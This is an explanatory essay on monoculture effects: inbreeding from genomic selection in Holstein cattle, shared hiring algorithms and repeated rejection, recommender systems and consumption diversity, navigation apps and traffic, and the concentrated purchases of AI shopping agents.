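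DNA testing speeds up both the loss and the gains because breeders no longer have to wait for a bull's daughters to grow up. The average age of fathers when their calves are born has fallen from six years to three. Net merit has risen by about $85 a year since 2010, compared with $40 a year in the five years before. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) found that yearly gains also rose in France, by 33 percent for Holstein bulls.

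Inbreeding is an externality because a farmer who chooses a less related bull of lower merit gives up some profit, while most of the benefit of preserving variety goes to other herds and later generations. Funes-Leal and Hutchins add that farmers who face hundreds of new bulls may rely on famous families as if they were brands. They compared the famous families, descended from the bulls with the most sons, to descendants of bulls with similar genetic merit but fewer sons. After 2009, inbreeding rose by an average of 1.35 percentage points more in the famous families.

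This doesn't prove that DNA testing caused the difference. A popular bull's descendants become more inbred anyway once there are enough of them to appear on both sides of the same pedigree, and for these bulls that would have happened at about the same time.

The cost is also uncertain. The paper's main estimates are $2.5 billion and $6 billion for 2011 to 2019, but its discussion gives about $500 million. All of these figures are based on a loss of $23 per cow for each percentage point of inbreeding. At that rate, a rise in inbreeding from 5.6 to 10.9 percent would cost about $120 per cow. If the $23 is a lifetime loss, less than two years of progress in net merit would offset it.

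The geneticist John Cole likewise told Hoard's Dairyman, a trade magazine, that genetic gains from selecting on net merit outpace the losses from inbreeding. He also warned that nobody knows whether further inbreeding would reduce performance gradually or cause a sudden crash.

### Capping how related the parents are

Computer programs help farmers avoid mating close relatives. This protects the next calves from inbreeding, but if everyone keeps using the same few bulls, unrelated mates become harder to find. The official evaluations therefore also penalize bulls that are closely related to the rest of the breed. *What Role Does Inbreeding Play in Genetic Base Changes?*, from CDCB, the council that runs these evaluations, gives the example of a bull called Supersire, whose penalty is 310 pounds of predicted milk.

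Optimum contribution selection is more direct. The breeder sets a limit on average relatedness, and a program finds the number of matings for each animal that gives the most genetic merit within it. If c_i is bull i's share of the matings, a_i his merit and r_ij his relationship to bull j, the program solves

maximize the sum of c_i × a_i
while keeping the sum of c_i × c_j × r_ij, over all pairs, at or below the limit

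The sum over pairs includes each bull paired with himself, which stops the program from giving one bull all the matings. Suppose bulls A and B are full brothers with merits of 100 and 98, and bull C is unrelated to them and has a merit of 90. A bull's relationship to himself is 1 and to his full brother 0.5:

| Share of matings | Average merit | Average relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| All A | 100 | 1.00 |
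| Half A, half B | 99 | 0.75 |
| Half A, half C | 95 | 0.50 |
| 40% A, 40% B, 20% C | 97.2 | 0.52 |

Compared with using only the two brothers, giving C a fifth of the matings reduces relatedness by almost a third and merit by less than 2 percent.

*A fast Newton–Raphson based iterative algorithm for large scale optimal contribution selection* cites simulations in which optimal contribution selection achieved up to 60 percent more genetic gain than selecting the top-ranked animals, at the same rate of inbreeding. But few breeding programs used it in 2015, according to *Most of the long-term genetic gain from optimum-contribution selection can be realised*, in part because breeders often can't give each animal the exact number of matings the method recommends. Also, no single breeder controls the whole dairy cattle population, so a company that limits sales of its best bull may lose customers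 to a rival that doesn't.

### The 1970 corn blight

Chief's mutation caused losses for decades before anyone identified it. A shared weakness can also be harmless until a new disease arrives. In 1970, an estimated 85 to 90 percent of American corn had "Texas" cytoplasm, a form of the material around the cell nucleus that stops a plant from making pollen. Seed companies liked it because it saved them from paying workers to remove the pollen-bearing tassels by hand. When they adopted it, they didn't know that it also made corn susceptible to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight.

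Bruns (2017) estimates in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* that the blight destroyed 15 percent of the crop, at a cost of $1 billion. Scientists had discovered the strain in the Philippines in 1961, so there had been some warning, but it didn't appear in the Corn Belt until 1969.

*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) emphasizes that the epidemic lasted a single season. Farmers buy new corn seed every year, so seed companies could return to other types of corn. A cattle breed would take much longer to recover from a shared weakness.

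### How cattle differ from people

Breeders can select much more strongly than parents. If a company keeps the best 40 of 1,000 young bulls, their average score is about 2.2 standard deviations above the average of all 1,000. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises a child's score by only about 1.1 standard deviations. Breeders also decide which animals mate and how many offspring each has, whereas couples who select embryos still have their own children. Embryo selection would therefore not cause the kind of inbreeding seen in Holsteins.

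Cattle also have shorter generations than humans. Milk yield rose by 79 percent over 40 years, or about eight generations of cattle. Eight human generations would take about 240 years.

A dairy farmer also judges the whole herd by profit, so one formula can weigh milk against disease in dollars. USDA acknowledges that the index puts no monetary value on animal welfare. Parents have no such common measure, and they would disagree about how to weigh a year of schooling against a small risk of mental illness.

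But cattle breeders are better placed to correct a mistake than people who select embryos. The US evaluations use records from more than 20 million cows, a bull's faults show up in his daughters within a few years, and USDA can revise the formula for everyone. Sellers of embryo scores have no such shared records, and some of the diseases they predict take decades to appear. Side effects would build up much more slowly in people, but they could also take much longer to discover.

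## Can everyone be worse off when every employer uses the same accurate ranking?

In theory, every employer can be worse off. If a shared ranking is only a little better than employers' own judgment, each employer can do best by using it, even though all of them would hire better people if none did. In two examples with fairly ordinary assumptions, the loss is about 4 percent or less, but researchers have also constructed extreme cases in which it is far larger. The larger dispute is about applicants, because a mistake in a shared ranking can affect the same person at one employer after another.

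Thousands of dairy farmers can buy semen from the same bull, but a person can usually take only one job, so employers who share a ranking can't all hire the top candidate. Most have to hire from further down the list, and the paradox depends on how accurate the ranking is there.

### Two firms and one star

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either uses a vendor's ranking or has its own staff rank the candidates. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same list. If both rely on their own staff, the two lists contain unrelated mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

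Suppose there are three candidates. One is a star worth 100 to either firm, and the other two are worth nothing. The rankings place the star as follows, with the other two in random order:

| | Star first | Star second | Star last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ranking | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| A firm's own ranking | 50% | 30% | 20% |

If both firms use the shared ranking, they hire the top two people on it. The star is one of them 80 percent of the time, so the two hires are worth 80 on average.

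If both firms use their own rankings, the firm that hires first gets the star 50 percent of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm chooses between the star and one remaining candidate, and it picks the star 65 percent of the time. It ranks the star first in 50 percent of cases and second in 30 percent, and in half of that 30 percent the candidate it ranked above the star has already been hired. The two hires are together worth 50 + 0.5 × 65, or 82.5, on average.

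The shared ranking is more accurate for the first hire, at 60 percent versus 50 percent. But when its top candidate is not the star, its second candidate is the star only half the time, while a fresh opinion would find the star 65 percent of the time.

The firms still choose the shared ranking. These are a firm's average payoffs:

| | Other firm uses the shared ranking | Other firm uses its own |
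|---|---|---|
| Use the shared ranking | 40 | 47.5 |
| Use own ranking | 38 | 41.25 |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other firm does, so both use it and get 40 each instead of 41.25. This happens because of an externality: a firm that joins the other on the shared ranking gains 2, but the other firm loses 7.5. The total is highest, at 85.5, when exactly one firm uses the shared ranking, but the firm using its own ranking would then do better by switching.

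Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's trip longer because they all take it.

### When the paradox occurs

Their theorem says that however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate shared ranking that both firms would choose and that would leave them with worse hires. It requires two conditions:

- When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on a list is on average better than the second person on that list.
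- The firm that hires second gets a better person, on average, if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

The proof starts with a shared ranking that is no better than the firms' own and gradually improves it. At first, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking does better by using its own. Eventually the shared ranking becomes good enough that the firm does equally well with either. But a firm using its own ranking would do better if its rival also used its own, because the rival's less accurate ranking would leave better applicants behind. So both firms are worse off sharing a ranking than if each used its own. If the shared ranking improves very slightly beyond this point, the firms strictly prefer it but are still worse off.

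This harm occurs only when the shared tool is slightly better than human judgment. If the shared ranking in the example were much better, putting the star first 70 percent of the time and second 15 percent, the two hires would be worth 85, more than the 82.5 from separate rankings. If the shared ranking were no better than the firms' own, the firms wouldn't both adopt it.

The model's other assumptions are that a candidate is worth the same to every firm and accepts any offer, that there is only one vendor, and that staff at different firms make independent mistakes. Real recruiters share many prejudices, so a second firm's opinion adds less new information than it does in the model.

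Whether the two conditions hold also depends on the kind of errors in the ranking. They always hold in the Mallows model, where a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. With three candidates, they also hold if the errors in the candidates' scores follow a bell curve. But they never hold in the Plackett–Luce model, another standard one, which fills the list from the top and gives better candidates a higher chance at each place. In that model, sharing a ranking does no harm, because the next name on a shared list is, on average, exactly as good as the top remaining name on a separate ranking.

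Even when the paradox occurs, the loss can be small enough to be hard to notice. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates and bell-curve errors, hires made with a shared ranking are worth about 4 percent less than hires made with separate rankings. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How large the loss can get

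Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove a limit on the loss for any number of firms and rankings. An equilibrium is a situation in which no firm gains by switching rankings alone. The price of anarchy is the best total the firms could reach by coordinating their choice of rankings, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. They prove that this ratio is at most 2, so in any equilibrium the firms get at least half of the best total. In the star example the ratio is 85.5/80, or about 1.07.

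The proof compares the people whom the firms would hire under the best plan with those they hire in equilibrium, keeping the hiring order the same. For each firm, either an earlier firm has already taken the person it would have hired under the best plan, or that person is still available. There are two cases:

1. The people already taken account for at least half of the best total. They all have jobs in equilibrium, so the equilibrium total is at least half of the best.
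2. The people still available account for more than half. If a firm alone switched to the ranking it would use under the best plan, it would get that available person or someone higher on the same list, who is on average at least as good. In equilibrium no firm gains by switching, so each firm must already be doing at least this well. Adding up the firms again gives at least half of the best total.

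The limit can't be lower than 2. For example, many firms might be hiring from a huge pool of candidates, in which one person is worth 1, another is worth almost 1 and the rest are worth nothing. The firms could share one of two rankings. The first always puts the best person on top and everyone else in random order. The second always puts both good people near the top, but in random order. Each firm prefers the first ranking because it guarantees the best person to a firm that hires first. If they all use it, they almost certainly miss the other good person and lose nearly half of the possible value.

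One condition of the guarantee is that no hire has negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that if some workers cost more than they produce, the equilibrium total can be negative even when the best possible total is positive.

The rankings must also be "stochastically consistent", meaning that if every other candidate's place is fixed, the better of the two remaining candidates is at least as likely to be ranked higher as lower. A ranking that is biased against a group can violate this. If the right order of two people is always at least 80 percent as likely as the wrong order, the limit rises from 2 to about 2.6. With no restriction, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms, but Kleinberg and colleagues prove this with a contrived example in which the firms' own rankings list the good candidates in reverse order.

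### When candidates choose too

Real candidates compare offers, and *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) models this in a large market where candidates prefer different firms but all firms want the same people. Firms score each candidate at their true value plus a random error. If firms share a score, the error is the same for all of them; otherwise each firm's score has its own error. Every firm makes offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and candidates take the offer they like best.

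When every firm uses the same score, candidates above the cutoff get offers from all of them and take their favorite, while those below it get none. If each firm scores candidates separately, candidates have many chances to get the one lucky score they need for a job. The cutoff therefore has to be higher, or more candidates would succeed than there are jobs.

One of their setups has 25 firms and jobs for half of the candidates. True values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and errors evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. The chances work out as follows:

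| Candidate's true rank | Shared score: gets a job, always at favorite firm | Separate scores: gets a job | Separate scores: gets favorite firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40th percentile | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 50th percentile | 50% | 63% | 4% |
| 60th percentile | 60% | 98% | 14% |
| 80th percentile | 80% | almost 100% | 34% |

Firms gain from separate scores, with an average hire at the 75th percentile, almost the best possible, compared with the 67th under a shared score. This gap is larger than in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples because there are many more firms and because the shared score here is no more accurate than the separate ones. Weak candidates gain from the shared score, which gives them a chance of being hired that they would not otherwise have. A candidate at the 80th percentile could reasonably prefer either system, since separate scores offer a safe job somewhere, while a shared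 score offers an 80 percent chance of the job they want most and a 20 percent risk of no job.

Separate scores also give an advantage to people who can send many applications. If the cutoff stays the same, a candidate at the 60th percentile has a 14 percent chance of a job with one application, 53 percent with five and 98 percent with 25. With a shared score, the chance is 60 percent however many applications they send. Peng and Garg note that among students using the Common App, a US college application system, those who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

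The advantage for firms depends on what kind of mistakes they make. Separate scores work well because a strong candidate's best score out of 25 is almost always higher than a weak candidate's. But if firms occasionally overrate someone enormously, a single such error can get anyone a job. In a later paper, Peng and Garg showed that with such errors, hiring under separate scores becomes close to random as the number of firms grows.

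They also tested the theory on census data, using simple models that predict whether a person has a high income. Five imaginary firms tried to pick high earners, either with one shared model or with five different ones. In Texas, the firms did better with five different models than with any one of them shared in 47 of 50 trials. In California this happened in only 19 of 50, so firms can't count on gaining from using different models. But the Texas applicants got jobs they preferred when the firms shared a model in all 50 trials.

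### Being rejected everywhere

The strongest objection to a shared ranking concerns the people it wrongly rejects. Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that one arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong anyone. A manager might reject an applicant for a silly reason, but the next manager won't share it. But if every employer uses the same algorithm, or different algorithms built from the same data, that reason can shut the applicant out of a whole field.

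Hedden and Raghavan retell the case of Kyle Behm, from a book by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. Employer after employer rejected his applications, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Applying to more employers didn't help, and at first he couldn't have known why. Such rejections can also prolong unemployment, because interviews get harder to obtain the longer someone is out of work, and some people give up looking.

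A shared algorithm might also do this to whole groups. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which Creel co-wrote, warns that it could "institutionalize systemic exclusion and reinscribe social hierarchy" (quoted by Hedden and Raghavan).

In later work, Creel argues that the people shut out could reasonably reject the whole system if an alternative that is easy to adopt would shut out fewer people rather than just move the harm to others. A gain in average accuracy doesn't answer their complaint, because the gain goes to other people.

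### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people without a job. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem, so he knows that sharing an algorithm can do harm. Their simplest example has two firms with one job each and three candidates, Alice, Bob and Carol.

There are six ways to rank three people. If the firms share a ranking, Carol misses out when she is last, which happens in two of the six. If they use separate rankings, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. Carol misses out when the firm that hires first puts Alice or Bob on top, which happens in four of its six rankings, and the other firm ranks whichever of them is left above Carol, which happens in three of its six. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 of the 36 pairs, so her risk is one third in both cases.

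This shows that rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all. When a firm hires Alice over Carol, Alice is no longer available, and Carol may be next on the shared list. But the case treats all rankings as equally likely, so they contain no information about who is good. When rankings are informative, sharing one changes who is left out but not how many. In the star example, the star goes without a job 20 percent of the time if the firms share a ranking and 17.5 percent if they don't.

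How sharing an algorithm affects groups depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If every one of them ranks some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group is shut out, whereas a few of its members may get jobs if firms use separate algorithms. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't shut out a whole group, but separate ones still could by bad luck, because someone whom every firm ranks second can end up without a job.

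Creel's objection might be stronger if a shared algorithm left the same people jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm takes account of new skills and recent work. Separate rankings can also leave out the same person repeatedly. Suppose one firm ranks Alice first, Bob second and Carol third, and another ranks them in the opposite order. If each firm hires only its first choice, Bob is left out, and he is left out again the next year even if both firms completely reverse their rankings.

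This is a good defense of a well-designed algorithm, but it helps someone in Behm's position less, because a mental health condition and an algorithm's response to it may both stay the same from year to year.

### Where the number of places isn't fixed

Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their argument fails if everyone above a fixed score gets what they applied for. If five lenders with fixed standards use the same score, they all turn away the same people. If their scores were unrelated, few people would be rejected by all five, but people who can't repay would also get five chances at a loan.

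Hedden and Raghavan think lending is mostly like hiring, because lenders have limited money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. The comparison holds only if lenders relax their standards when they have money left over. A lender that refuses every loan above a certain risk will lend less if its score wrongly marks people as risky.

The argument applies even less well to public benefits when everyone who qualifies is entitled to them. If several agencies use the same faulty eligibility score, the person they wrongly refuse loses the benefit and nobody else gets it in their place.

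The number of applicants whose résumés are read by a human isn't fixed either. Suppose two firms each read five of the same ten résumés. With a shared ranking, they read the same five, and nobody reads the other five. With unrelated rankings, an average of 7.5 résumés are read by at least one firm. Creel cares most about this stage. Hedden and Raghavan reply that being read is often worth little if it doesn't lead to a job, though they concede that it can bring interview practice and some encouragement. They also argue that people who are screened out still had a chance, just as a team that misses the playoffs had a chance at the championship when the season began.

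Even in hiring, the number of filled jobs can fall if firms all pursue the same few candidates and their searches fail. Hedden and Raghavan regard this as a small caveat.

### What employers learn from whom they hire

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously than exclusion. Firms that evaluate people separately have more information between them than a single algorithm of the same quality provides. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, separate rankings led to better hires than an ordinary shared ranking, but a shared ranking that averaged all the firms' separate scores led to slightly better ones.

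They find the loss of exploration the most compelling objection. An unlucky start can be enough to cause it, as in their model with two options. If the first few recruiters on a site like LinkedIn scroll past someone's profile, the software may stop showing it. Hiring limits this problem because firms can't all hire the same favorite, so some have to try people ranked lower.

Hedden and Raghavan simulated 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring. In each round, every firm hired the available candidate who looked best to it, and all firms then saw how each hire performed. Firms that began with different information hired better people overall and formed a more accurate picture of who the best candidates were than firms that began with the same information. This held for every number of firms tested.

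The simulation favors separate firms by assuming that employees' performance reviews are public, though real companies don't publish them. It also assumes that firms never experiment on purpose.

### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana, Creel and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90 percent of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. By May 2023, over 60 percent of the hundred largest American companies used the same vendor, HireVue. The researchers obtained data from another vendor, pymetrics, whose algorithms screened 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

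Applicants to these employers play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, planning ability and trust. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then recommends or rejects each applicant. It rejects about 42 percent of applications on average, and a human is unlikely to review those. The company reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so one bad session can affect every application in that period.

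US regulators define adverse impact as a group's pass rate being less than four-fifths of the most successful group's, with a gap too large to be chance. Across all jobs, 52.5 percent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 percent from White applicants passed, a difference too small to count as adverse impact. But combining jobs can hide discrimination. If an algorithm recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall pass rates for men and women could still be equal.

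When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data. These popular positions received 25.87 percent of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants the figure was 14.74 percent. If these positions had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have passed.

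These figures cover only people who stated their race, about 40 percent of the total. They are good evidence that the vendor's models had unequal results, but not that sharing a vendor caused the inequality. Most positions had models that no other employer used, and an employer with its own algorithm could have had the same problem. The law also allows some tests with unequal results if they serve a real business need, and the study couldn't show whether these models did.

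The results on repeated rejection are more direct evidence about the effects of sharing a tool. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, as did 4 percent of those who applied to ten. Even if every position rejected half of its applicants, only 0.1 percent of people would be rejected by all ten if the decisions were unrelated. But only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4 percent is about 20 people. About 84 percent of applicants applied just once.

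If the same people are rejected repeatedly more often than chance predicts, that doesn't mean the rejections were mistakes, because ten careful human recruiters would also often reject the same unqualified person. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, and they acknowledge that this limits what their result on repeated rejection can show.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejection in that experiment was about as common as expected by chance. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the excess may come from relying on one vendor. But Kline's team had made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing, which removed the main reason that different employers would reject the same person.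 The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often real people would face repeated rejection without a shared vendor.

Some of the overlap did come from shared models. The researchers found 42 models that more than one employer used, and a person who applied to two employers using the same model got the same score from both. Few people did this.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants on models for jobs they hadn't applied to. Of the 939 people scored on 495 models, even the least successful passed 52 models, or 11 percent. But people don't apply for every kind of job. When simulated applicants applied only to jobs related to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

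The data end at the vendor's recommendation, so they don't show who eventually found work or whether Hedden and Raghavan are right that the total number of people without a job stays the same. They do show that people who applied to several of these employers often had fewer separate chances than they had applications.

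## Do shared recommenders and shopping agents make people choose the same things?

Shared recommenders and shopping agents sometimes make people choose the same things. In one large retail experiment, recommendations concentrated sales on popular products, but a newer recommender at Netflix spread viewing across more titles, and people watched slightly more. AI agents that choose on people's behalf tend to make far more similar choices than people do. How much that matters depends on what they are choosing. Employers who share a ranking compete for the same few candidates, and drivers who take the same road get in each other's way, but millions of viewers can stream the same film without affecting one another.

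### How choices train a recommender

Recommenders learn from what people choose, and people choose partly from what recommenders show them. This feedback loop can turn an early lead into a lasting one. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, model it with two products, white and black. Left alone, each customer would buy white with probability p. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and the customer follows the recommendation with probability r. The chance that the next customer buys white is therefore

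p(1 − r) + r if white is ahead
p(1 − r) if black is ahead

Suppose 60 percent of customers would choose white on their own, and half of all customers follow the recommendation. If white gets ahead and stays there, it ends up with 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5, or 80 percent of sales. If black does, white gets only 30 percent. If sales start tied, white ends up ahead about 62 percent of the time and black about 38 percent. A few early sales can therefore make the less popular product the bestseller. In both cases, sales are more concentrated than the 60–40 split that would occur without recommendations.

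Individual customers may see more variety than before, like the jazz, metal and folk fans who all ended up with the same mix of the three, but the group as a whole may choose fewer different things. Suppose four viewers each watch two shows that none of the others watch, and a recommender persuades each of them to replace one of their shows with the same two hits. Each viewer now watches three shows instead of two, but the group watches six different shows instead of eight, and the two hits account for eight of the twelve viewings.

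Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, measure variety across users separately from variety within each user. They place every item on a numerical scale of genres. Variety across users is how far apart people's average genres are, and variety within a user is how widely one person's choices spread around their average. If one viewer watches films at 1, 2 and 3 on the scale and another watches films at 7, 8 and 9, a recommender that moves both to 4, 5 and 6 removes all the variety across users but leaves the variety within each user unchanged.

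Anwar and colleagues define a filter bubble as variety across users divided by variety within each user's choices. By this measure, a recommender can shrink people's bubbles just by giving everyone the same blockbusters. Something close to this happened in their simulations, where recommenders that relied on past behavior reduced variety across users and had little effect on variety within them. The items also differed in quality, so some of the convergence may simply mean that people found the better ones.

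### From early retail studies to Netflix

Most of the early evidence came from simulations. In a 2018 simulation by Chaney and colleagues, summarized by Anwar and colleagues, the overlap between what different users consumed grew over time. In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) provided better evidence from a randomized experiment with 1,138,238 users of a large North American retailer, some of whom saw recommendations and some of whom saw none. Recommendations made sales more concentrated across a wide range of product categories, and those based on what other customers had bought had a larger effect than those based on what they had viewed. Individual shoppers explored new kinds of products, but similar shoppers explored the same ones.

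The experiment measured a loss of variety but gives little reason to think anyone was worse off. Even niche products sold more with recommendations than without them, though they lost market share because sales of popular products grew more. If a niche product goes from 10 sales to 12 while a hit goes from 100 to 150, the niche product's share falls from 9 to 7 percent, but its maker still earns more.

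At Spotify, the pattern was nearly the reverse. Holtz's *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* reports a field experiment on personalized recommendations. Later papers cite it as evidence that personalization narrowed what each person listened to but spread total listening over more items. The recommendations also affected what people played in parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed. A 2020 Spotify study by Anderson and colleagues also linked recommendations to less varied listening by individuals.

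Part of the disagreement comes from differences between markets. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated eight kinds of recommender on real purchase records from Amazon and listening records from the music site Last.fm. They varied uptake (here, the share of choices people take from the recommender's list) from 0 to 100 percent, and retrained the software every month for two simulated years. On the Amazon data, higher uptake generally concentrated sales. With three of the recommenders, the average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled from no uptake to full uptake. On the Last.fm data, overlap rose by 15 percent at most, and with one recommender it fell slightly. The Last.fm users had 9,254 artists to choose from, while the Amazon customers had 1,448 items, so the Last.fm users' choices overlapped less to begin with.

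People who relied more on the recommender also had more varied individual consumption at the end of the two years. But at any fixed level of uptake, each person's variety declined over time. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this decline to the feedback loop, but it looked similar at every level of uptake, so the recommender may not be the main cause. When the simulated people chose for themselves, 40 percent of their options came from things they had bought before, which could narrow their habits even without a recommender.

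The best recent field evidence comes from *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender Netflix had at the start, while the other got every improvement released during the period. The updated recommender suggested the top 5 percent of titles less often and moderately popular titles more often, but the bottom half of the catalog hardly gained.

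Viewing became more varied both across users and within them. Concentration of viewing, measured as the chance that two randomly chosen plays are of the same title, fell by 1.2 percent, and the number of different titles per person rose by 1.2 percent. Viewing time rose by 0.37 percent, or about 13 seconds per hour watched. People also finished, or watched a good part of, 1.3 percent more titles, though the average title they started was about as good a match as before.

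Aridor and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data a recommender needs. When there is too little data on a lesser-known film to predict who would like it, the recommender suggests a hit instead. Better software can identify a film's audience from fewer viewings, but it still has too little data on films that almost nobody has watched. This would also explain why older recommenders concentrated sales more. Fleder and Hosanagar had already pointed out that simple recommenders can't promote a product that has no sales history, however much some customers would like it.

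All of the authors worked at Netflix, and the experiment compared a good recommender with a slightly better one, so it can't show what people would watch without a recommender. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate the effects of larger changes. Recommending only popular titles would cut viewing by 12 percent and make it much less varied. Recommending titles at random would cut viewing by 16 percent and add hardly any variety. If these estimates are right, Netflix's recommender already spreads viewing about as widely as random suggestions would, and people watch more with it.

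None of these studies found that viewers or shoppers lost anything because others chose the same things. More viewing doesn't prove that people are better off, since they may watch more than they would like to. The newest evidence goes against the old worry that personalized recommendations inevitably push everyone toward the same hits.

### When everyone takes the same road

On a road, each additional driver slows down the others. Suppose 1,000 people drive from a suburb to the city every morning. A side road always takes 25 minutes. The highway takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. Half of the drivers take each road out of habit, so the highway takes 20 minutes and the average trip takes 22.5 minutes.

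Now one driver on the side road gets a navigation app, which sends her to the highway. She saves 5 minutes. Her car adds just over a second to the trip of each of the 500 people already there, or 10 minutes in total. The total loss is larger than her gain, but almost all of it falls on others. As more people get the app, drivers keep switching until there are 750 cars on the highway and both roads take 25 minutes. Then nobody is better off than before the app, and the 500 people who were already on the highway lose 5 minutes every morning.

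The same app would have helped if all 1,000 drivers had started on the highway. Without the app, their trip would have taken 30 minutes. The app would have moved 250 of them to the side road and cut everyone's trip to 25 minutes. So whether navigation helps depends on what drivers would do without it.

Travel times on different roads may even out when only a small share of drivers use a routing app. *Integration of Information Patterns* (2017) simulated a highway through Pasadena, California, and the streets on either side of it. Travel times became equal when about 17 percent of drivers used an app. But Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, show mathematically that when most drivers use apps, congestion can swing back and forth between highways, because they all leave the slow road for the fast one, which then slows down.

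Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated morning traffic in three Italian cities with routes from six services, including Google Maps and TomTom. They raised uptake from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. When traffic was light, the services usually lowered carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, the results depended on uptake:

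| City | Drop in the number of road segments used, at full uptake | Uptake with the lowest emissions | Beyond that uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | 70–80% | Savings shrink |
| Milan | 4–7% | 60–70% for Bing Maps and Mapbox, 100% for the others | Savings shrink for Bing Maps and Mapbox |
| Rome | 10–14% | 20–70%, depending on the service | Savings shrink, and four services end up 0.5–9% worse than no app |

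The differences between the cities make sense because the services moved drivers in Florence to a main road that had room for them, whereas in Rome they added cars to roads that were already busy. The largest reductions were in Milan, where Google Maps and TomTom lowered emissions by 19 to 22 percent when everyone used them. Every service lowered emissions in Milan, even though drivers there used fewer roads.

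The simulation measured emissions, not travel times, though traffic jams usually worsen both. It also used the routes each service recommends for typical traffic. Real apps can react when a road fills up, so Cornacchia and colleagues may overstate how much drivers would crowd onto the same roads. They also cite a Google simulation in Salt Lake City in which Google's routing cut travel time by 6.5 percent.

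Google has since measured part of this effect on real roads. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten large US cities. On some days, Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 congested stretches of road per city if another route took a similar time. On the other days, it gave its usual directions. The change affected fewer than 2 percent of trips. Speeds rose by about 2 percent on the congested stretches and by 0.35 percent on all the roads affected, including those that received the extra cars.

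A gain of 0.35 percent saves about four seconds on a 20-minute trip, but everyone on those roads gets it, whether or not they use the app. The result shows that traffic is slightly slower than it needs to be when each driver gets their own best route, though not that navigation apps have made traffic worse than it was without them. More coordination may bring much larger gains, since *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) cites a study in which choosing the best routes for drivers as a whole cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30 percent.

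### What AI shopping agents buy

A recommender leaves the final choice to a person, but an AI agent can also make the purchase. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites a survey which found that about 23 percent of US consumers bought something with help from AI in December 2025. Most of them probably asked for advice and then chose for themselves, so far fewer people are likely to use agents that choose for them.

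In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store that displayed eight real Amazon products at a time, in two rows of four, and asked three AI models to pick one that would suit "a typical person". They treated each product's share of a model's picks as its market share if that model did all the shopping.

Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25 percent of the time. If all shoppers switched from GPT-4.1 to Claude, sales of that watch would rise by about 80 percent. Some brands of stapler never sold. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash also moved large shares from some products to others. The model favored products in the bottom row of the page before the update and those in the top row afterward.

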